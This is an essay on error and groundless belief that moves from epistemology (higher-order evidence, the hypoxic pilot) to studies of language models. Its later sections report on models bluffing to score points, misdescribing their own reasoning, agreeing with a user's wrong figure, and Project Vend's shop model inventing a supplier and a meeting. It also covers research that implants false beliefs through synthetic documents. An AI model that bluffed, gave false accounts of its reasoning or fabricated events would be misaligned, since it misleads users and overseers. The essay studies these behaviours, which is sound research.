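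He can dismiss the five witnesses by denying that they are independent. Perhaps they have been talking to each other. Sometimes that is true, as when Nixon's aides agreed that Martha Mitchell was unwell. But if he explains away every witness like this, he can't learn anything from the check, and Christensen's own view gives him some support. Christensen proposes that people should revise their beliefs only so far as they have reason, independent of the disputed beliefs, to think the other person equally reliable. The more of their beliefs the other person rejects, the less they have left to base such a reason on. The proposal is meant to spare them from having to answer a stranger in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is insane. It is sensible advice for dealing with the stranger, but if he follows it himself, he will feel the least pressure to change his mind where he disagrees most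 with everyone else.

### A pilot short of oxygen

A person can also get evidence about her own reliability when nobody disagrees with her. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. The standard example is hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair judgement. In *Lucky to Be Rational*, Elga describes a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga says she should become much less confident that she did the calculation correctly. She may not notice any hypoxia, which can set in "without the pilot even knowing", according to *Hypoxia* by the American pilots' association AOPA.

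The altitude matters to the pilot in a way it doesn't to anyone else. A colleague on the ground with the same fuel figures can work out the answer and ignore how high she is flying. Christensen makes the same point with a drug trial. A volunteer has a 50 per cent chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. This should make him doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but it is irrelevant to a healthy person solving the same problem. So two people can have the same facts, but one should be less sure than the other of what follows from them.

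But suppose the pilot's calculation was sound. Philosophers disagree about whether the altitude should still make her doubt it. Tal's *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks it should. If she reasoned well, the warning is misleading. If she reasoned badly, she should already have corrected her answer based on the fuel figures, so the warning adds nothing.

Christensen's example of the bill shows how strong this argument is. Given a bill of $71.20, Ruth's share cannot be $45. No fact about wine, tiredness or Tom can weaken the connection between the bill and $43, so if she relies fully on her reasoning, no warning should ever change her mind. Christensen concludes that she must partly set that reasoning aside, even though it is correct, because otherwise she would be using her calculation to prove that she can do it correctly.

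Tal's dilemma is true of what the fuel figures support, but the pilot can't use it to decide what to do, because she would need to know whether she had reasoned well, and she doesn't. If she flies on and lands safely, she has been lucky, because she would have felt equally sure with too little fuel. Christensen seems right about what she should rely on, but his view has the awkward result that a pilot with a perfectly good ground for her belief may have to stop relying on it. She also can't comfortably keep the belief while accepting the warning. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality* (Munroe, 2023) discusses why it seems irrational to think that something is true but that one's evidence doesn't support it.

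She is still far better off than the man at §69. Hypoxia can spoil her difficult calculations before it stops her reading a dial, so she can check the altitude, put on an oxygen mask and do the sum again. She can still trust enough of her judgement to act on her doubt. The man who is wrong about his address has no comparable remedy, and he doesn't know which of his abilities he can use to look for one.

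### Trust without evidence

A pilot has to trust her eyes when she reads the altimeter. If she had tested them with an eye chart before take-off, she would still have been trusting the optician and her memory of the result. Crispin Wright, in "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?" (2004), argues that people are sometimes entitled to trust such things without evidence. His main case is something a person must presuppose in order to inquire at all. She may trust such a presupposition if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure.

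This gives Descartes a better answer than the one he gave. He does not have to prove that he is sane before he starts thinking, because any proof would rely on the abilities in question. It also explains the pilot's case. The altitude gives her sufficient reason to doubt her arithmetic, so she loses her entitlement to trust it but keeps her entitlement to trust her eyes.

Wright does not claim that an entitlement makes anything more likely to be true. Carrie Jenkins has objected that he shows at most that it is sensible to go on trusting our faculties, not that it is rational to accept that they work. A simpler problem for someone worried about delusion is that a man whose illness began this morning is just as entitled to trust himself as his healthy brother is, as long as neither has any reason for doubt. If his wife becomes worried or a doctor writes to him, he has a reason, but the illness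 may have damaged his ability to recognise it as one. People can use Wright's view to decide when they may stop looking for proof of their own sanity, but not to find out whether they are sane.

### What a person can check

A person can check a particular belief or ability by using others she has no special reason to doubt. Records help because they don't change with her state of mind. In the drug trial, the volunteer watches tapes of his earlier sessions and sees himself heatedly defending obviously wrong answers, something he could never have learned from how his reasoning felt at the time. She can also consult people who formed their opinions independently, and give most weight to those she had good reason to trust before the disagreement began.

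Some checks work only if a person sets them up while she is well. AOPA sent some of its staff to training to learn their own symptoms of oxygen shortage, since these differ from person to person. Similarly, some people who have had a psychotic episode write down how it began, for example with three sleepless nights and a sense that strangers were signalling, and ask a sister to tell them if it starts again. The warning may still fail, but it is based on signs they identified themselves when they were well.

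A person cannot check all of her judgement at once, because she needs some of it to do the checking. Nor can she rely on feeling clear-headed, since the volunteer felt that way both with the drug and without it. A check also helps only if she is willing to accept an unwelcome result. The woman who believed that someone drew her blood while she slept could put a camera by the bed and decide, before watching the film, what she would conclude if it showed nobody. If it shows nobody and she says that the intruder must have altered it, she has learned nothing from it about her arms, though her response may help her sister recognise that she is deluded.

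## When is a machine's false output an error of reasoning, and when is it a malfunction?

Suppose the camera by the woman's bed also goes wrong, and sends "Person detected" to her phone at three in the morning although nobody is in the room. A loose wire may have set off the alert. Or every part may have worked properly, and the software, which looks for upright moving shapes, classified a curtain moving in a draught as a person.

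Alan Turing distinguished the two in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. A machine makes an *error of conclusion* when it types something false, which is possible only if people attach a meaning to its output. Turing was answering the claim that machines can't make mistakes. He thought that people who made this claim had in mind abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no parts to break. A real machine in perfect order can still type falsehoods. It might just type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might draw conclusions by scientific induction, which we must expect to go wrong occasionally.

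Turing put both false outputs in the same class, but the difference between them matters for §74. The inductive machine's output rests on observations, which are at least something like a ground, while the other machine's "0 = 1" rests on nothing. Turing's division therefore helps us ask whether a machine worked as designed, but it doesn't help us ask whether the machine reasoned.

### Bent levers and missing entries

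Wittgenstein, whose 1939 lectures on mathematics Turing attended, also wrote about machines that can't break. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he remarks that we often talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, and forget that they might bend, break off or melt (§193). We do this when we use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a certain movement. We can work out from a drawing of two cogwheels which way the second will turn, but we have to look at real cogwheels to see how they move. When people do philosophy, he says, they start to think that a machine's possible movements are already in it in some mysterious way (§194).

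An adding machine with a bent lever might give 13 for 7 + 5. We call it faulty because its makers built it to add, although a mathematician could describe a different function that it computes flawlessly. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini says, roughly, that a machine *miscomputes* when it gives a different output from the one specified by the function it is computing. To apply this definition, we must know which function the machine is computing without inferring it from the output alone, so Piccinini relies on what the machine is for.

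Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argue in "Miscomputation" (2013) that malfunction is only one kind of miscomputation. Engineers specify what a system should do, design a method, write the method as a program and run the program on hardware, and they can go wrong at any of these stages. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions wrong, because a table it used for division lacked five entries. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the answer is about 1.33382. No part had broken, and every chip did exactly what its circuits made it do. Turing's phrase about how a machine "was designed" could mean the plan, which these chips followed, or the purpose, which they didn't fulfil.

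Intel's chip also shows that a regular error need not have grounds. At §143 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is learning to copy the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If he writes digits at random, the teacher can't continue the lesson. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, she is tempted to say that he has misunderstood, because she can see a rule in what he does. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. The pupil may well have a ground for his systematic mistake, if he thinks this is what she showed him. The Pentium got the same divisions wrong in the same way every time, but it had no such thought to serve as a ground. A mistake that happens only once can still have grounds, as the shopkeeper's total did, though he may never forget to carry the one again.

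### Three birthdays

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 11 May 2025 in which the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these "hallucinations", although they have little in common with seeing things that aren't there.

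As far as anyone knows, nothing in the computer had broken, so these were not errors of functioning. By Turing's wording they were errors of conclusion, because the dates were false. But three different dates in answer to one question hardly look like conclusions. Kalai and colleagues argue that training leads to such outputs even if every sentence in the training text is true:

1. Consider the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, and half are random errors.
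2. Any language model can do this task. We count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise.
3. A model that fits its training text well and hardly ever produces errors would sort well. So if nobody could sort the statements well, the model must produce errors.
4. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can sort claims about the birthday of a person whom the training text doesn't cover.

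They prove that, apart from two corrections,

*rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors*

One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. This is small for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The other correction measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold, and it should also be small after the first stage of training. In a simple setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only that first stage should give false birthdays at least about a fifth of the time.

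A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know", and developers could train it to do so when it is unsure. But most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" would. If tests deducted even a hundredth of a point for a wrong date, the guess would lose about 0.007 points on average. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in exams.

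The birthdays therefore fit neither of Turing's classes well. The program did what its training had encouraged, so it did not malfunction as a broken adding machine does. But it also did what the user had asked it not to do. If anything went wrong, it was at one of Fresco and Primiero's earlier stages, when people decided what to reward.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, treats many hallucinations as an unavoidable result of learning from limited experience. He distinguishes false memorisation, where the output contradicts something in the training text, from false generalisation, where the model extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. Bertrand Russell's turkey makes the second kind of error. It expects dinner on the day of its slaughter, and has an excellent ground for doing so, because dinner has always come. But nobody can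 infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. DeepSeek-V3 had ample grounds for answering with a day and a month, but apparently none for choosing 15 June. Its answer was more like a person's guess at the number of sweets in a jar, except that a person usually makes it clear that they are guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. This question contained everything needed to answer it, so a user could show where the answer went wrong by pointing to the letters.

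### Asking again

A model that gets a question wrong sometimes repeats the error when asked again and sometimes makes a new one. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this with 16 models on eight sets of questions. One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the possible answers, Llama3-8B switched between drugs. Llama3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

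On Med-HALT, a medical test, changing the form of the question hardly affected the models' overall accuracy, but it changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the errors were mostly consistent. This contrast makes sense, because people repeat misconceptions in the text that models learn from. A model that repeats one is rather like the king of §92, who learned from everyone around him that the world began with him.

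Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, studied two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they reworded the question ten ways without adding hints, and also varied the instructions and settings:

| Result | "I don't know" not invited | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
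| Never right, but sometimes expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never expressed uncertainty | 36% | 4% |

Most of the stubborn errors were therefore replaced by an expression of doubt at least once, which suggests that many of them were bluffs. Kim and colleagues call the errors in the top row "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know it was Noah. Such an error looks like a mistake on the correction reading of §74, since the right answer is already available.

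But a single right answer is weak evidence that a model knew the answer all along. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered only 17 per cent of thirty rewordings correctly, and Llama 13 per cent. Someone guessing a birthday at random thirty times would have about an 8 per cent chance of being right at least once.

Other errors are more consistent. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), 68.4 per cent of the confident errors made by models with further training repeated the same invented name in all ten samples. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who changed the wording. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) classes 1,213 of 2,014 errors as highly consistent. Asking a different model may not help much either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that many language models make the same errors about everyday situations, down to particular questions, so their agreement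 is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is scatter. They use a standard equation from statistics:

*error = bias² + variance*

Suppose a room is at 20 degrees. A thermometer that always reads 23 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. One that reads 17 half the time and 23 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first thermometer and 1 for the second. They sampled Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models at least thirty times on most questions and tasks. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. It was lower in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones on easy questions, but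 not on the hardest.

A model may still be reasoning when its errors vary from one attempt to the next, just as people adding up a long column of figures go wrong in a different place each time. Averaging several answers reduces this variation but not bias, so repeating a question helps catch careless slips but is a poor way to catch misconceptions. Whether the errors vary or repeat does not settle whether the model had grounds for its answer.

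### A cake at 450 degrees

The friend at §71 has a false belief that doesn't fit into what he knows. Researchers can now deliberately put a false statement into a language model and see how well it fits. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B: stating the fact in the model's instructions, editing the part of the model that stores the fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that treat the fact as true. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

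They then tested the implanted facts in three ways. They asked the model for work in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. They challenged the model, told it that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact. Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, and applied them to the implanted facts.

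Training on documents worked best. The model used most of the facts in related tasks and maintained them when challenged. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to think hardly changed the result. The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the cube in physics problems but could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. This is a little like patients who say that the nurses are poisoning them but still eat their meals.

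The standard probes classed most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then built stricter probes for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, missing only the most plausible ones, about recent events. Slocum and colleagues rightly warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, since the invented documents may leave other traces, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

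The model may not have a ground for baking at 450°F, even though the documents caused its answer. A person who had read 40,000 such documents would have an excellent ground, but she could also say that she had read the claim in a cookery book, and she would trust it less on learning that the book was a hoax. Llama kept the facts it had been trained on when told that the training was false, so it does not seem to have held them because it took the documents to be reliable. The experiment measures fit much better than grounds.

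Later work also gives reasons for caution about fit. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that described cheating on tests as acceptable. The models then described cheating favourably, but the implanted view did not change what they learned from cheating. When they later learned to cheat in training, they still began to misbehave more widely, as models without those documents tend to do. An explicit instruction that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour.

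Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact between special markers in its prompt as its own knowledge. Training on ten thousand facts raised the rate at which the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt from 9 to 86 per cent on simple questions. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. Before training, these words appeared often when the model worked with a false fact, but after training they appeared hardly more often for false facts than for true ones. Under repeated questioning, the trained model gave up its facts more readily than models trained on a single fact. Also rewarding the model for not mentioning its source raised its scores on some tests of belief, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that this made the scores harder to trust. A model can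 learn to pass a test of belief without holding the belief, just as a patient who wants to leave hospital can learn what to tell the doctor.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to keep a correct answer under pressure if it also gets related questions right. Their score multiplies how often the model answers a question correctly by its average success (a geometric mean) on related questions. If it is always right about who held an office but right only 90 and 40 per cent of the time on two related facts, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly thirty times out of thirty, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent when the researchers added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong name. In their main tests with the same model, pressure from other speakers reduced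 accuracy by 17.6 points for answers with high scores and 28.8 points for answers with low scores. Accuracy on related questions therefore helps to predict whether an answer will withstand pressure, which repeating the original question can't do.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models have anything like Wittgenstein's hinges. They tried to persuade eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to give up five truths, including that the earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used appeals to friendship and general scepticism, but no evidence against the particular truth. Every model gave way on at least one of them, either accepting the falsehood or suspending judgement. The newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship better, but gave way when the researchers argued that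 their confidence merely reflected their training.

A person who can't answer a sceptic usually goes on believing that she has hands. None of the models similarly kept a claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument against it. This is some evidence that they don't treat these truths as hinges. The evidence is limited because Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given point if it did so in any of five conversations, and they didn't try the same arguments on people. A model may also be going along with the user without any change in what it would do elsewhere.

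### The steps on the page

When a person's belief looks groundless, we can ask her for her reasons. Models also give reasons when asked, and often write out their reasoning before answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks whether this written reasoning shows the steps Claude really took or is "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how information moves through Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like the painter in the *Blue Book* who points to the sample afterwards, it described a way it could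 have reached the answer. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another unfamiliar method in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers. Both are still methods for adding, though they are quite unlike ours.

In a harder case, the user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had worked out 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the answer should have been 3.

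This answer had a ground, because the model relied on what the user had said. Relying on someone's word is one of the most common ways to have a ground, and Marta did the same with the railway's leaflet. But the model's account of its ground was false. The lawyer who believed in his client because of the cards, but would have cited the evidence in court, was in a similar position.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) observes that earlier tests mostly planted a misleading hint and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The paper instead compares a model's written and internal strategies directly, on a wider range of tasks. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks written reasoning and internal computation as a model answers TruthfulQA questions. It finds that the two develop more similarly when the written reasoning is faithful,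 especially near the end. Some difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning was to be expected, because the measure was chosen to separate them.

The evidence is mixed. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) cites work suggesting that when the written reasoning fails, the model's internal states may still contain the right solution. Written steps are therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer on hard problems, where it has to use them, than on easy ones.

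### A shopkeeper in a blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The model, which they called Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. That night it wrote that it had gone in person to sign the contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

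The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees answered that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting with security that never happened, in which someone told it that it had been made to think it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic could not say for certain why the episode began or how it ended.

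This closely resembles the case of the friend at §71. The disturbance was transient, and it concerned the sort of thing a person can hardly be mistaken about. Claudius also had abundant information that it was a language model, and neither the visit nor the blazer fit with that information.

We can still guess that the blazer came from the model's training text, where nearly every shopkeeper is a person with clothes and a way of getting to appointments. A model trained to continue text may continue that story without having any reason to think it owns a blazer. Once the conversation with Sarah was in its records, however, later messages could draw on it, much as Michael Gwilliam's suspicion of his daughters drew on noises that nobody else heard.

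Claudius's recovery was just as odd, because it gave up a false claim partly on the basis of a meeting it had invented. The date was real and somewhat relevant, since people do play jokes on 1 April. Even so, this looks less like Marta reading the new timetable than like AR recognising her paralysed arm as her own again after cold water was put in her ear. This was one episode in one model, and Anthropic's later trials used newer models, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

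### Is anyone mistaken?

If language models have no beliefs, none of their outputs is a mistake in the sense of §74, which is about false beliefs. Marta's leaflet gave the wrong time, but only Marta was mistaken. On this view, the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were false text, and only a reader who believed one of them would be mistaken.

Murray Shanahan, in "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022), warns against saying that a bare language model believes things, because it only predicts how text continues and does not check its predictions against the world. Davidson also sets a high standard for belief, holding in "Thought and Talk" that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken.

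Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, came close to testing this. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Moore had noticed that such a sentence can be true but nobody can sensibly assert it. The models mostly recognised the oddity, and accepted the sentence far more often if the speaker was reading its first half from a worksheet. But when Zheng and colleagues asked separately what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and what state of mind a speaker must be in to say something, a model's two sets of answers didn't match. Some models mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning. They seem to have learned a rule about sentences rather than worked out what the speaker believed.

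However, Llama 3.3 70B used its false baking temperature in code, estimates and arguments, whereas a leaflet can't use its false departure time to work out when Marta will reach the coast. Slocum and colleagues, drawing on Dennett and others, treat such behaviour as the mark of belief. Sokol and colleagues also count a model as having a belief, in a modest sense, if it endorses a statement, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Zheng and colleagues' result counts against the claim that models understand belief. But Davidson's standard may be too high, since small children have beliefs before they can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence.

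The modest sense of belief seems enough for asking about grounds. In that sense, the case for saying that a model believes what it outputs varies from one output to the next. The case is fairly good for the cake temperature, since so much else in the model's behaviour depended on it. There is almost no case for the birthdays, because the model gave a different one each time.

### What to check

These experiments suggest several checks on a false output. None is decisive alone:

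| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same program on another computer | Whether a broken part caused the output | Whether a program in good order is reasoning |
| Repeat and reword the question, and invite "I don't know" | Whether the error is stable, scattered or a bluff | Whether a stable error has a ground |
| Ask about related facts | How well the error fits with the model's other answers | Whether the model relies on those answers |
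| Offer a true correction, and separately a false one | Whether the model tells good reasons from mere pressure | Why it gave the wrong answer in the first place |
| Remove the supposed ground | Whether the answer depends on it | Whether the model treats it as support |
| Trace the internal steps | Which information led to the answer | Whether that information was a reason or only a trigger |

The last two rows do not distinguish a ground from a cause, but a variation on the cosine question would help. Suppose a researcher deletes the user's remark about having got 4 by hand, and the model's answer changes. The remark made a difference, but perhaps only because it mentioned the number 4, as Marta's flight time put 9.40 into her head. The researcher then replaces the remark with one about having four cats. If the model still answers 4, the number was probably only a trigger. If it answers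 4 only when the user claims to have done the sum, and less often when the user admits to being bad at sums, it is treating the remark as evidence, and its wrong answer has something much closer to a ground.
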